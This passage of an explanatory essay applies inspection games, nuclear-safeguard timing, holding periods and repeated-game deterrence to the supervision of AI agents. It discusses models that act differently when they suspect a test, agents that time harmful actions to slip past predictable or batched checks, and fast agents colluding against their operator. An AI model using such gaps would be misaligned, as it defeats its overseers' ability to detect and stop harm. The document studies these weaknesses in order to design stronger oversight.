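Models also make the opposite mistake. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described a real deployment still estimated a 15% to 55% chance that they were being tested. An agent that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would also behave well in much of its real work, as long as it stayed unsure.

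### What would settle the disagreement

Prediction is the least threat to a supervisor who can verify what proposals are worth and accepts every one above an announced threshold, because she has already told the agent what she will do. Random checks need a draw that the agent can't predict, which is fairly easy to arrange if the agent can't access the random device. The pessimistic view depends on whether the agent can predict what a check will miss, which better random numbers don't change. Prediction matters less for deferral, because an agent that shares its supervisor's goals and correctly predicts her answer loses nothing by not asking.

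Whether tests before release justify trusting an agent depends on whether it behaves differently when it recognizes a test. AUROC scores can't settle this, because they measure only how well a model recognizes tests when asked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) comes closer by comparing how often a model mentions being in a test during safety tests and during ordinary use. The rates were similar except in tests of attempts to get around its safeguards, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

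A more direct experiment would make two versions of each task, one easy to recognize as a test and one hard, assign them to the agent at random, and compare the violation rates. The developer would also need to compare these rates with the rate in real use. To show with 95% confidence that the rate in real use is below one in 1,000, she would need about 3,000 real uses without a violation, and a reliable way to detect violations.

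A supervisor who checks proposals at random could have a separate model try to predict from her records which ones she will check. If the model predicts better than the announced odds allow, her selection isn't random enough.

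## When delay decides whether harm can be stopped

Even a check that the agent can't predict may come too late. If the shop's agent deletes the order records along with every backup, an engineer who finds out an hour later can take away its permissions, but she can't get the records back. To save them, she would have had to act within the critical time, while the deletion could still be stopped. The detection lag is the time between the action and her learning of it, and the response lag is the time from then until her intervention takes effect. She can stop the harm only if the two lags add up to less than the critical time.

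### Critical times in nuclear safeguards

Game theorists took the idea of a critical time from nuclear inspections, which are meant to detect and deter the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. In the 2022 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates how long a state would need to turn diverted material into the metal parts of a bomb. It calls this the conversion time and uses it to work out how quickly inspectors must detect a diversion.

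| Starting material | Conversion time |
|---|---|
| Plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233 as metal | 7–10 days |
| Unirradiated compounds, mixtures and scrap containing these | 1–3 weeks |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20%, or thorium | 3–12 months |

The estimates assume that the state already has every facility it needs, has tested the processes and has built the non-nuclear parts. They also leave out transport and final assembly, so most real attempts would probably take longer.

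*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an earlier edition of the glossary, under which detection time should roughly match conversion time. That edition allowed longer times in states where the agency had found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The 2022 edition defines detection time more loosely, as an estimate of the time available to detect a step on the way to a weapon. Planners then set targets for each state, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within a given period.

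If detecting the conversion of nuclear material into weapon parts takes as long as the conversion itself, no time is left to respond. Suppose inspectors visit every ten days and a state starts converting plutonium metal just after they leave. The inspectors find out on day ten, when the parts may be finished. To stop the work, they would have to visit at intervals no longer than the conversion time minus the response time.

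### How many inspections a critical time requires

*Timely inspection and deterrence* (Canty, Rothenstein and Avenhaus, 2001) models this problem as a game, and *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives the full solution. An inspector has *K* inspections to spread over a long period, which is divided into *N* intervals, each as long as the critical time. The plant operator may start one violation at the beginning of any interval, or comply throughout. An inspection at the end of that interval misses the violation with probability β and otherwise catches it in time. Any later inspection is too late. Both sides make their plans in advance.

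As in the earlier inspection game, let *g* be the gain from a successful violation and *L* the loss from one that the inspector catches in time. If she covers an interval with probability *q*, a violation in that interval is worth

*g* − (1 − β)(*g* + *L*)*q*

The operator would choose the interval with the lowest *q*, so the inspector does best to make them all equal, at *q* = *K*/*N*. An operator who violates in equilibrium is equally likely to start in any interval. Violations stop paying when

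*K*/*N* > *g*/[(1 − β)(*g* + *L*)]

If inspections never miss, this threshold is *g*/(*g* + *L*), the same as for random checks of proposals, except that it applies to intervals of time.

Avenhaus and Krieger give the example of a museum night watchman who works a 12-hour shift. A thief needs a quarter of an hour to carry off a treasure, so the shift has 48 intervals. If the penalty for getting caught is three times what the treasure is worth to the thief, the watchman has to cover a quarter of the intervals. That means 12 rounds, or one an hour on average.

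The number of rounds must rise in proportion to the thief's speed. If he needed only 90 seconds, the night would have 480 intervals and the watchman would have to make 120 rounds, each lasting at most 90 seconds. An agent that can do the same damage ten times faster therefore requires ten times as many inspections, even if it takes no more actions than before.

The schedule doesn't have to look random. The watchman could draw one of the four quarter-hours by lot and make his round in that quarter of every hour. Each quarter-hour would have a one-in-four chance of a round, which is enough against a thief who has picked his moment in advance. But a thief hiding in the building would see the first round and know he had 45 minutes before the next one. An agent that can read the log of its supervisor's checks has the same advantage.

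In *Optimal Scheduling of Inspections*, Krieger and Avenhaus (2018) find that a fixed number of inspections doesn't deter an operator who can see each one, which is also the weakness of the engineer's three-night schedule. Fixing only the average number avoids this problem but may take more effort.

False alarms can make deterrence impossible. In the model of Canty and colleagues, a false alarm harms both sides. An operator who complies goes through every inspection, while one who violates early avoids most of them, so the inspector should inspect most often at the start.

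In one of Avenhaus and Krieger's examples, the operator gains 19 from a violation that succeeds, loses 19 from one that is caught, and loses 1 from each false alarm. Each inspection has a 25% chance of a false alarm and misses one violation in 16. By their formulas, 33 inspections over 50 intervals are enough to deter the operator, compared with 27 if there were no false alarms. Over 120 intervals, no number is enough. An operator who complies through 67 inspections loses 16.75 on average to false alarms, slightly more than it would lose by violating in the first interval when an inspection is certain to follow. A supervisor whose checks often interrupt good work can therefore weaken deterrence by adding more of them.

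### Harm that grows with time

Some harm builds up gradually and has no single point of no return. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, give the example of a plant that lets sewage into a river. The damage grows with every day of pollution and may in extreme cases become irreversible. The inspector therefore aims to keep the time between violation and detection as short as possible.

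In a 1982 model by Diamond, which later work extends, an inspector makes one surprise inspection during a period and a guaranteed one at its end. If she always made the surprise inspection at the midpoint, the operator would start polluting just afterwards and continue for half the period. Her best strategy is to pick a random time in the first 63% of the period, with later times more likely. An operator who starts at the very beginning is then inspected after 37% of the period on average. One who waits until 63% has passed faces only the final inspection, which is also 37% of the period away. Every starting time in between gives the same average delay.

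This advantage depends on keeping the inspection hidden. The table gives the average time to detection as a share of the period, based on Avenhaus and Krieger's results for error-free inspections.

| Inspections before the final one | Operator can't see them | Operator sees each one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.8% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 21.4% | 33.3% |
| 3 | 15.0% | 25.0% |

If the operator sees each inspection, the inspector can't do better than to space them evenly. Avenhaus and Canty (2005) study this kind of sequential game in *Playing for time*. Missed violations also remove much of the advantage. In Rothenstein and Zamir's model, if a hidden inspection misses half of violations but never raises a false alarm, the average detection time is 61% of the period.

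### The chance of stopping an action in time

The shop's engineer may check at random moments instead of fixed intervals, at an average rate of λ checks per minute, with each check revealing any harmful action under way. We can find the chance that no check comes for *t* minutes by dividing that time into *n* tiny slices. Each slice contains a check with probability λ*t*/*n*, so all of them are empty with probability (1 − λ*t*/*n*)ⁿ. As the slices get smaller, this approaches exp(−λ*t*), where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*.

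Let *T* be the critical time and *r* the response lag. A check helps only if it comes within the first *T* − *r* minutes. If *T* is greater than *r*, the chance of stopping the action is therefore

1 − exp(−λ(*T* − *r*))

If *T* is less than or equal to *r*, the chance is zero.

Suppose the supervisor checks once every 30 minutes on average and needs 10 minutes to respond. If the critical time is 60 minutes, she stops the action 81% of the time, because 1 − exp(−50/30) = 0.81. If it is 6 minutes, she can never stop it, however often she checks. The table shows what would help. A holding period, which is a wait between a proposal and its execution, lets her find and cancel the plan before anything happens.

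| Change | Critical time 60 minutes | Critical time 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 0% |
| Twice as many checks | 96% | 0% |
| Response in 1 minute | 86% | 15% |
| Twice as many checks and response in 1 minute | 98% | 28% |
| Holding period of 54 minutes | 97% | 81% |

A holding period of *h* minutes changes *T* to *T* + *h* in the formula. With a critical time of 6 minutes, the first 4 minutes of waiting achieve nothing, because they only bring the total up to the 10-minute response lag. She would need a holding period of about 94 minutes to stop 95% of such actions.

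These results hold only if each check covers everything the agent has under way. If each check covers only one proposal, waiting can't make up for a lack of reviewers. A holding period doesn't remove blind spots either.

Regular checks can work better than random ones, even if the agent knows the schedule. Suppose the engineer checks every 30 minutes. If the critical time is 60 minutes and the agent starts right after a check, she detects it within 30 minutes and stops it 10 minutes later, so she always succeeds. If the critical time is only 30 minutes, she always stops that agent too late, while random checks at the same average rate would stop it in time 49% of the time. Unpredictability is useful only when she can't check at least once every *T* − *r* minutes.

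### Punishing what nobody could stop

As in the shop example with late checks, a penalty can deter an action that the supervisor cannot stop. Late detection has different effects in Avenhaus and Krieger's two kinds of inspection game. In the critical-time games, the operator gains as much from a violation that the inspector finds too late as from one she never finds. In the games about growing harm, the operator gains more the longer the violation lasts but faces the same penalty no matter when the inspector finds it.

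Let *s* be the chance that the supervisor stops the action, *v* the chance that she finds it sooner or later, and *P* the penalty if she does. If the agent gains *g* from an action that she doesn't stop, the action is worth

(1 − *s*)*g* − *vP*

With a critical time of 6 minutes, *s* is zero. But if a review of the logs the next morning finds 90% of harmful actions, a penalty of 2 makes an action with a gain of 1 worth 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 to the agent. Any penalty above 1.11 makes the action a net loss. If she can also stop 81% of actions, the penalty only has to exceed 0.21.

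A later penalty, like any other, deters the agent only if the agent expects it and will still have something to lose when it comes. Its effect also depends on how much weight the agent gives to the future. A penalty doesn't prevent mistakes. If the agent deletes records because it wrongly believes that a copy exists, it expects no penalty, so only a quick enough supervisor or a holding period can save the records.

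### Delays for the agent, the supervisor or both

A delay helps the supervisor only if it slows the agent more than it slows her. The next table adds a 54-minute delay to the earlier example, in which she checks every 30 minutes on average and takes 10 minutes to respond.

| Who has to wait an extra 54 minutes | Critical time 60 minutes | Critical time 6 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81% | 0% |
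| The agent | 97% | 81% |
| The supervisor | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 81% | 0% |

A delay that adds the same amount to *T* and *r* cancels out. A company could easily impose one by accident. If it makes every change to its live site wait an hour, and the command that cancels a change counts as a change, the rule gives the engineer no extra time to cancel a change.

Stock exchanges have faced the same problem at much higher speeds. A market maker is a firm that posts prices at which it will buy and sell a share. When news makes a posted price out of date, the firm tries to cancel it while other traders try to buy or sell at the old price. Most exchanges handle messages one at a time, in the order they arrive. If the market maker and nine equally fast traders all react to the news at once, the cancellation arrives first only one time in ten.

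Budish, Cramton and Shim argue in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015) that a flaw in market design lets traders profit from public news that everyone sees at the same moment, so firms keep spending money to become slightly faster. They compared the prices of a futures contract on the S&P 500 index and a fund that tracks the same index. As competition made traders faster, the median duration of profitable gaps between the two prices fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from a typical gap hardly changed.

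They propose frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then carries out all the trades at a single price. Suppose fast traders react to news in 0.1 milliseconds and a market maker in 0.2 (invented figures).

| Rule | How often the market maker cancels in time |
|---|---|
| Orders handled one at a time | never |
| Equal delay of 0.35 milliseconds for everyone | never |
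| Delay of 0.35 milliseconds for the traders only | always |
| Auction every 100 milliseconds | at least 99.8% of the time |

In the auction, the traders' advantage of 0.1 milliseconds matters only if the news arrives during one particular 0.1-millisecond stretch of the interval, which happens one time in 1,000. Even then, the traders have to outbid each other, which shifts much of the profit to the market maker. In a letter to the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, Budish and colleagues add that continuous markets are designed as if computers and communications were infinitely fast. They expect batching to make small flash crashes less likely, because more orders would be available to absorb a sudden trade.

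Exchanges have also tried short delays, known as speed bumps. The American exchange IEX holds incoming orders for 350 microseconds, cancellations included, so a market maker with an outdated price gains nothing from the delay. But IEX immediately updates certain orders whose prices follow those on other exchanges, so they are usually up to date by the time a fast trader's order gets through. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha introduced a delay of one to three milliseconds that didn't apply to certain orders from market makers. Economists disagree about whether this raised trading costs across the Canadian market. Alpha changed its fees at the same time, which makes the delay's effect hard to isolate.

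An agent with standing permission to act is like a trader facing an outdated price. The engineer gave the permission under earlier conditions and may want to withdraw it before the agent uses it. But batching protects her less than it protects a market maker, because an agent can choose when to act, while news arrives at random. Suppose the shop carries out all changes on the hour and she needs ten minutes to cancel one. A change submitted at a random time has a one in six chance of leaving her too little time, but an agent that always submits at one minute to the hour can do so every time. Holding each change for at least ten minutes after it is submitted would prevent this.

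### The harm that waiting can do

A holding period slows down good proposals as well as bad ones. Suppose each minute of waiting loses the shop *w*, a proposal is harmful with probability *q*, and the harm is *D* if nobody stops it. A wait of *h* minutes that is long enough to help then gains the shop, on average,

*qD*[1 − exp(−λ(*h* + *T* − *r*))] − *wh*

Suppose *qD* = 10, the critical time is 6 minutes, and the checks and response lag are the same as before. If *w* is 0.05, the best holding period is about 61 minutes, and it gains the shop about 5.5 per proposal. If *w* is above about 0.21, the shop does better with no holding period. A short holding period can be the worst choice, since 4 minutes would delay every proposal without stopping any harm.

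The loss from waiting can be much larger when the agent is responding to an emergency. Suppose thieves are emptying customers' gift cards at 50 a minute and the agent proposes to block them. During a 54-minute holding period, the thieves would empty another 2,700 cards. Because the delay allows these losses, the supervisor would want the agent to act before she has read anything.

She could let the agent take steps she can easily reverse and hold only the rest for review. The agent could then suspend all gift cards immediately but would have to wait before deleting any accounts. This limits the loss from a wrong decision to an hour or so without gift cards.

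But an exemption for emergencies gives an agent a reason to describe its plan as an emergency response, and a search over thousands of plans may find a harmful one that fits that description. The engineer should therefore define the exempt actions in advance and have software apply the definition, because deciding each case herself would bring back her response lag.

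## When delay changes behaviour in repeated dealings

The shop can switch a wrongly suspended gift card back on within the hour. When harm is reversible and the agent will keep working for the same supervisor, she only has to respond to violations soon enough that the agent does better by complying. She still has to stop irreversible acts in time. Game theorists call such an ongoing relationship a repeated game, because the same players meet period after period and can base each choice on what happened before.

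### How much lag good conduct can survive

Suppose the agent gets *c* per period while it complies, a higher payoff *b* while it violates, and a lower payoff *p* once the supervisor permanently revokes its permissions. Her detection and response lags total *d* periods, so a violator gets *b* for *d* periods and *p* in every period after that. With a discount factor of δ per period, a payoff *d* periods away has weight δᵈ.

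A payoff of 1 in every period from now on is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Compliance is therefore worth *c*/(1 − δ), and violation is worth

[*b*(1 − δᵈ) + *p*δᵈ]/(1 − δ)

Compliance is at least as good if *c* ≥ *b* − (*b* − *p*)δᵈ, which rearranges to

δᵈ ≥ (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *p*)

For example, if *b* = 3, *c* = 2 and *p* = 1, the right-hand side is 1/2. With a discount factor of 0.99, δᵈ is 0.505 after 68 periods and just under 0.5 after 69, so the agent complies if the lag is at most 68 periods. The limit is 6 periods with a discount factor of 0.9 and 692 with a discount factor of 0.999.

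A harsher punishment extends the limit only slowly. If *p* falls from 1 to −7, the agent tolerates 229 periods of lag instead of 68. If *p* falls to −97, the limit is 458 periods.

The agent gains more from a long run of violations than from a single one. With a lag of 68 periods, an agent that violates once gains 1 and later loses about 50.5, measured in today's payoffs. If it keeps violating until the punishment arrives, it gains about 49.5 for the same loss. So an agent that has already broken a rule, and expects the same punishment whatever it does next, has good reason to keep breaking it. The supervisor can weaken that incentive by punishing less if the agent stops or reports itself.

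A long lag does less damage if another player reacts quickly. *Delayed Perfect Monitoring in Repeated Games* (Kinateder, 2009) gives an example with three players, each of whom gets 3 if all cooperate. A lone defector gets 4, which falls to 2 once a second player stops cooperating and to 1 once all three have stopped. If everyone sees everyone else's actions immediately, cooperation can last when the discount factor is at least 1/3. If two of the players see each other's actions one period late, those two need a discount factor of at least about 0.414. However long the lag, a discount factor of 1/2 is enough in this game, provided that at least one player sees each defection at once.

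An automatic monitor could be that early witness for the shop. Suppose it can't remove the agent's permissions, but after one period it can undo enough of a violation to cut the agent's payoff from 3 to 1.9. Violating is then worth 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1.9 = 1.911 per period on average, even if the engineer never reacts. Complying is worth 2, so the agent does better by complying, however slowly she reacts.

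### Whether the agent counts minutes or steps

Suppose each period in the example lasts a minute and the agent takes one step per minute. The shop then buys faster hardware, which lets the agent take 100 steps per minute. If all three payoffs grow in the same proportion, the right-hand side of the condition is still 1/2. How much lag the supervisor can allow then depends on how the agent discounts future payoffs.

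| Agent | Steps per minute | Longest lag at which it complies |
|---|---|---|
| Before the speed-up | 1 | 68 minutes |
| Faster, discounts 1% per minute | 100 | 68 minutes |
| Faster, discounts 1% per step | 100 | 68 steps, or about 41 seconds |

An engineer who learns of a violation after five minutes can still deter an agent that discounts by the clock, but to deter one that discounts per step, she would have to learn of it in less than a minute.

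The meaning of a discount factor is unclear for a trained system. Economists usually treat it as a measure of impatience, but Kinateder notes that it can also be the probability that the players will meet again in the next period. If the shop has a 1% chance of replacing its agent on any given day, the discount factor is 0.99 per day, and a fast agent discounts no more per day than a slow one. If the agent's job has a 1% chance of ending after each step, the discount factor is 0.99 per step.

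Developers also often train models with a discount factor, usually applied at each step, that gives less weight to rewards arriving many steps later. This affects which behaviour training strengthens, but the finished model may not weigh the future in the same way, especially on tasks unlike those it trained on.

Some agents may give no weight to later punishments. If training scores each task separately, the agent never gains by giving up reward in one task to earn more in the next. Suppose a task lasts 50 minutes and the engineer needs 60 to respond. According to the formula, she could keep a patient agent honest despite that delay, but an agent trained on separate tasks will have finished before she can affect its reward.

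A developer could try to measure an agent's discounting by offering it 2 points now or 3 points later, and varying the number of steps and minutes in between. If only the steps affect its choice, faster hardware will shorten the lag it tolerates. But the agent might behave differently when it recognizes a test.

### Why late reports can reduce mistaken punishments

So far, the supervisor has always learned exactly what the agent did, though sometimes late. When her evidence is noisy, reporting it later can help. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) shows this with two partners who can each work or shirk. Neither sees the other's effort, and both see only noisy news about how their business is doing.

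Suppose each partner gets 2 if both work and 1 if both shirk. If only one works, the shirker gets 3 and the other gets 0. At the end of each period they see a good or a bad signal. The signal is bad with probability *f* = 0.1 if both work and *q* = 0.3 if one shirks. They agree that after a bad signal, with probability α, they will both shirk for ever. Neither has to commit to this punishment, because shirking is the best response to a partner who shirks.

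Let *v* be each partner's average payoff per period under this plan, and *g* = 1 the gain from shirking once. On that per-period scale, shirking now gains (1 − δ)*g*. It also raises the chance of punishment by (*q* − *f*)α, and punishment reduces the later payoff from *v* to 1. The smallest α that deters shirking therefore satisfies

(1 − δ)*g* = δ(*q* − *f*)α(*v* − 1)

But the partners also get bad signals when both are working. Every such signal can set off a punishment that nobody deserves. With α as small as possible, these mistakes reduce the average payoff from 2 to

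*v* = 2 − *g*/(*q*/*f* − 1) = 2 − 1/(3 − 1) = 1.5

Greater patience doesn't help here. It would let the partners use a smaller α, but a mistaken punishment would then destroy a future they value more.

Now suppose they receive their signals in batches of *T* and consider punishment only if every signal in the batch is bad. With *T* = 2, two honest partners get two bad signals only 1% of the time. If one of them shirks in either period, the chance rises to 3%. A single threat therefore deters shirking in both periods, and the average loss from mistakes is spread over the two:

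*v* = 2 − [1/(1 + δ + … + δᵀ⁻¹)] × *g*/(*q*/*f* − 1)

When δ is close to 1, batches of two halve the loss. They also don't encourage a partner to shirk twice, because shirking twice only doubles the gain from shirking once, but raises the chance of two bad signals from 1% to 9%, four times the increase from shirking once.

| Signals per batch | Average payoff of a very patient partner | Smallest discount factor that works |
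|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.909 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.985 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.998 |

Larger batches raise the smallest workable discount factor because the punishment comes later and an all-bad batch is rarer. If the agent's discount factor is 0.99, the supervisor can benefit from waiting for two signals, but this rule no longer works if she waits for three. Evdokimov and Rahman (2014), in *Cooperative Institutions*, calculate that with batches of 20 and the payoffs and signals from their experiment, the players would have to expect their relationship to last more than 1,000 years, even though each period takes 0.15 seconds.

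Players need much less patience under a less lenient rule. In their experiment, the probability of a bad signal is 25% if both players cooperate and 50% otherwise, and the discount factor is 699/700. Without delay, no equilibrium that depends only on the shared signals gives the pair more than 20 of a possible 30 points per period. If signals arrive in batches of 100, the players could consider punishment whenever at least 37 are bad, compared with an average of 25 if both cooperate. The pair would then expect about 29.4 points per period.

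### Why acting more often can also hurt

Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce distinguish a shorter reporting lag from a shorter action period, which lets players reconsider their conduct more often. They find that when signals are noisy and the interest rate is low, meaning that players are patient, either change makes cooperation harder.

Suppose the engineer's only evidence about the shop's agent is praise from customers. Messages arrive on average once an hour when the agent complies and once every five hours when it violates (invented figures), so the engineer can only treat a lack of messages as evidence against it. The payoffs are still 2 for complying, 3 for violating and 1 after punishment.

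| How often the agent can change its conduct | Chance of silence if it complies | Chance of silence if it violates | Best average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2 hours | 13.5% | 67.0% | 1.75 |
| Every hour | 36.8% | 81.9% | 1.18 |
| Every minute | 98.3% | 99.7% | cooperation fails |

A good agent is almost as likely as a bad one to be silent for a minute. Any punishment strong enough to deter a one-minute violation would fall on the good agent so often that it would gain nothing by complying. Speed is therefore a problem even though the engineer sees every message immediately.

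She can partly solve this by reviewing the messages less often. If the agent can change its conduct every minute, but she reviews the messages only every two hours and considers punishment only if there are none, a patient agent can expect a payoff of about 1.38. The agent still knows that a lapse in any of the 120 minutes makes it more likely that she will find no messages.

With perfect monitoring, there is nothing to gain from this. If an honest agent never produces a bad signal, *f* is zero and the engineer never punishes by mistake. She can then get full cooperation at any batch size if the agent is patient enough. Quicker reports, shorter action periods and a lower interest rate all have the same effect in that case, because each gives the later punishment more weight in the agent's decision.

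Obara and Bhaskar (2019), in *Reputation and Information Lag*, extend the result to a case closer to supervision. A firm meets a new customer each period, much as an AI service might do one task for each of many users. The firm chooses high or low effort, and the customer decides whether to buy without seeing which it chose. The quality of the product is a noisy sign of the firm's effort and becomes public after a lag, which may be random. If low effort would gain the firm *G* and a good sale at high effort is worth 1, the firm's best average payoff is

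1 − [1/(1 + *E*)] × *G*/(*q*/*f* − 1)

Here *q* and *f* are the chances of bad quality with low and high effort, and *E* is the expected discounted wait until any report arrives. With *G* = 0.5 and the earlier signal probabilities, a very patient firm gets 0.75 if reports arrive immediately and 0.875 if they always arrive one period late. If each report is equally likely to arrive immediately or two periods late, the average lag is still one period, but the firm gets only 0.857. This is because the first report arrives after only 0.75 periods on average, so one threat covers fewer decisions.

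A supervisor who pools evidence should therefore release it at regular intervals. The formula gives the best payoff possible in any pure-strategy equilibrium. It holds only if the firm is patient enough and the lag has a fixed upper limit.

### Keeping separate threads

Delay causes another problem when players receive information at different times. Suppose a report about Monday reaches the engineer on Tuesday but may not reach the agent until Wednesday. On Tuesday the agent doesn't know whether she has seen bad news, so it can't tell whether her next move will be a punishment or a violation of their agreement.

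In *Delayed-response strategies in repeated games with observation lags*, Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2014) handle late reports by having players wait before responding to them. They assume that every report arrives within *K* periods and that all players know this. The players divide the game into *K* + 1 threads and treat each as a separate game. If *K* is 2 and each period is a day, what they do on day 4 depends only on what happened on day 1, and what they do on day 7 depends only on what happened on days 1 and 4. Days 2, 5 and 8 belong to the second thread, and days 3, 6 and 9 to the third. By the time a thread continues, everyone has received all the reports from its earlier days.

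Each thread is then the original game without lags, played once every *K* + 1 periods, so its discount factor is δᴷ⁺¹ instead of δ. If an outcome is possible without lags whenever δ exceeds some threshold, it is possible with lags whenever δᴷ⁺¹ exceeds that threshold. In the agent's case, cooperation without a lag needed a discount factor of 1/2. With *K* = 2 it needs about 0.794, the cube root of 1/2, and with *K* = 67 it needs about 0.99, which agrees with the earlier limit of 68 periods.

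This proof places no restriction on how noisy the reports are. But each report needs a timestamp so that the players know which period it is about. An engineer who learned only that "the agent dropped a discount-code box at some point" wouldn't know which thread to punish.

If the lag has no upper limit, some report may always be missing when a thread continues. Fudenberg and colleagues prove similar results for that case under further conditions. One result covers two players whose signals are almost perfect once they arrive. Another covers players who receive noisier public signals and can exchange messages every period. A small share of the signals may never arrive.

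The engineer probably wouldn't run her shop this way. If she discovers on Thursday that the agent broke a rule on Monday, she has no practical reason to let it affect only every third day's work. The threads are a way of proving that lags alone don't rule out cooperation between patient players. They restore what the players could have achieved without lags, but they don't capture the gains from pooling noisy evidence.

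They also assume that the players face the same game every day, but the shop has ordinary days and sale days. A thread that stopped on an ordinary day may be due to continue during a sale, when its next instruction makes no sense. In *Games with Delays* (2015), Berwanger and van den Bogaard adapt the method to games that move between a finite number of states. Their strategies keep a collection of imaginary games without lags and continue one only when the real game is in a matching state. They call this a Frankenstein approach because it stitches one game together from pieces of several.

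The lag must again have an upper limit, and the players must always know the current state, though not what the others have done. Berwanger and van den Bogaard also need payoffs that don't change if the players add a few periods at the start, and for which interleaving two sequences of periods gives a payoff between those of the two sequences. A long-run average meets both conditions, but a discounted total does not. If the next sale is a year away, a thread waiting for it pauses for a year, and an impatient agent may hardly care about a punishment that comes so late. The result therefore doesn't cover agents like those in the 68-period example.

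### Experiments on quick reactions

In the laboratory, people cooperate much more when they can respond to each other quickly. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, had students play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Pairs played for 60 seconds and then changed partners. Each player earned 10 points when both cooperated and 4 or 8 when both defected. When only one defected, the defector earned 14 or 18 points and the other player earned nothing.

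In the continuous version, players could switch at any moment and saw each other's choices almost instantly. Another version divided the minute into eight subperiods, and players saw each other's choices only at the end of each. In the one-shot version, they did not see each other's choices until the minute ended. The table shows the median share of time that pairs spent in mutual cooperation once behavior had settled.

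| Payoff for defecting alone / for mutual defection | Continuous | Eight subperiods | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 / 4 | 93% | 75% | 0% |
| 18 / 4 | 89% | 50% | 0% |
| 14 / 8 | 91% | 0% | 0% |
| 18 / 8 | 81% | 0% | 0% |
| All combined | 89% | 25% | 0% |

In later sessions with between 2 and 60 subperiods, cooperation rose almost in a straight line as the subperiods got shorter. With one-second subperiods, cooperation came close to its level in continuous time.

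Standard theory predicts no cooperation in any of these versions, since both players know when the game will end. Nobody can punish a defection at the end, so both players should defect then. They therefore have nothing to lose by defecting just before that, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the start. Friedman and Oprea explain the results by assuming that players accept a small loss. A player who cooperates until the other defects, and then responds after a lag τ, loses at most (*x* + *y* − 10)τ compared with the best possible timing. Here *x* is the payoff for defecting alone, *y* is the payoff for mutual defection, and τ is measured as a fraction of the minute.

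Players took a median of 0.62 seconds to respond to a defection, or about 1% of the one-minute game. With the mildest payoffs, the possible loss was therefore 0.08 points out of about 10. With eight subperiods it was 1 point, and with the harshest payoffs it was 2 points. Players in the continuous version usually defected only in the last three seconds, if at all.

Some players tried to exploit the other's reaction time. One switched to defection and back before the other could respond, gained a fraction of a cent, and repeated this many times within a few seconds. The other player eventually defected, and she stopped. Both players had human reflexes. An agent that acts a hundred times faster than its supervisor could do this constantly if the supervisor responded only to its current action, so the supervisor would have to respond to its past actions instead.

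In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (2011), Bigoni, Casari and colleagues also found very high cooperation in games of a fixed length. When games lasted 60 seconds on average, cooperation was about the same whether the end was fixed or random, but when they lasted 20 seconds, it was higher with a fixed end. With experience, players learned to defect later. An AI agent that works out its best strategy backwards from the end of a task might defect sooner.

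*Continuity, Inertia, and Strategic Uncertainty* (Calford and Oprea, 2017) used a different game, based on timing, and varied how long players had to wait before they could respond. Behaviour changed gradually as the wait grew longer, rather than suddenly once there was any wait at all. Fast reactions also help less in larger groups. In *Continuous Time and Communication in a Public-Goods Experiment*, groups of four decided how much to contribute to a common pool, either continuously over ten minutes or at ten fixed moments. Continuous time had a weaker effect than in simpler games, apparently because the players had trouble coordinating.

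Cooperation among fast players can also harm everyone else. Friedman and Oprea mention a computer system from the early 1990s that let airlines change fares rapidly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep prices high and cost consumers up to $2 billion. If two of the shop's agents can see and answer each other's actions within milliseconds, it may be easy for them to sustain an arrangement that the engineer doesn't want.

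### An experiment on late, noisy signals

Evdokimov and Rahman tested whether delaying noisy signals improves cooperation. They had 248 students at the University of Minnesota play a prisoner's dilemma with periods of 0.15 seconds. The game had a 1 in 700 chance of ending after each period, so it lasted 105 seconds on average. Players saw a line instead of each other's choices. The line moved up with 75% probability if both had cooperated, and 50% otherwise.

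Some pairs saw the line move in real time, while others saw its movements only at the end of each 15-second block. In theory, the delay could have raised a pair's joint payoff from at most 20 points to more than 29, but it lowered cooperation by 10 percentage points, from about 56% without delay. Letting players tell each other how they planned to respond to the signals raised cooperation by 11 percentage points. A version with one-second periods, which gave players more time to think, had no significant effect.

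Delay reduced cooperation mainly at the start of a game. When the researchers controlled for both players' opening choices, delay no longer had a significant effect on how much of the game they spent in mutual cooperation. This suggests that players were less willing to begin by cooperating when they knew feedback would come late, not that they misread the pooled evidence afterwards. Delay made no significant difference in the practice games. A pilot study with 66 students and somewhat different rules also found that delay reduced cooperation.

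Evdokimov and Rahman cite a real cartel that also preferred frequent reports. It controlled much of the railroad freight in the United States in the late nineteenth century, and it published statistics every week so that its members could check on one another, although the theory suggests that it might have done better to delay the statistics.

The theory shows only that a good equilibrium exists, and the players still have to find it. They would have to settle on a lenient rule and trust each other to follow it through long stretches without news. An engineer could announce such a rule to her agent in advance, and an agent might apply it more consistently than students do. But these experiments involved only people, all with similar reaction times, so they can't show whether that would be enough.

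The table brings together the conditions under which a longer delay matters when harm is reversible.

| Situation | Effect of a longer delay on good conduct | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor learns exactly what happened, and δᵈ stays above (*b* − *c*)/(*b* − *p*) | None | The later punishment still outweighs the gain |
| She learns exactly what happened, but δᵈ falls below that level | Harms | The violator gains too much before she responds |
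| The agent speeds up and discounts per step | Harms much sooner | The same number of minutes contains more steps |
| The agent's task ends before she can respond | Harms | No punishment reaches the agent while it matters |
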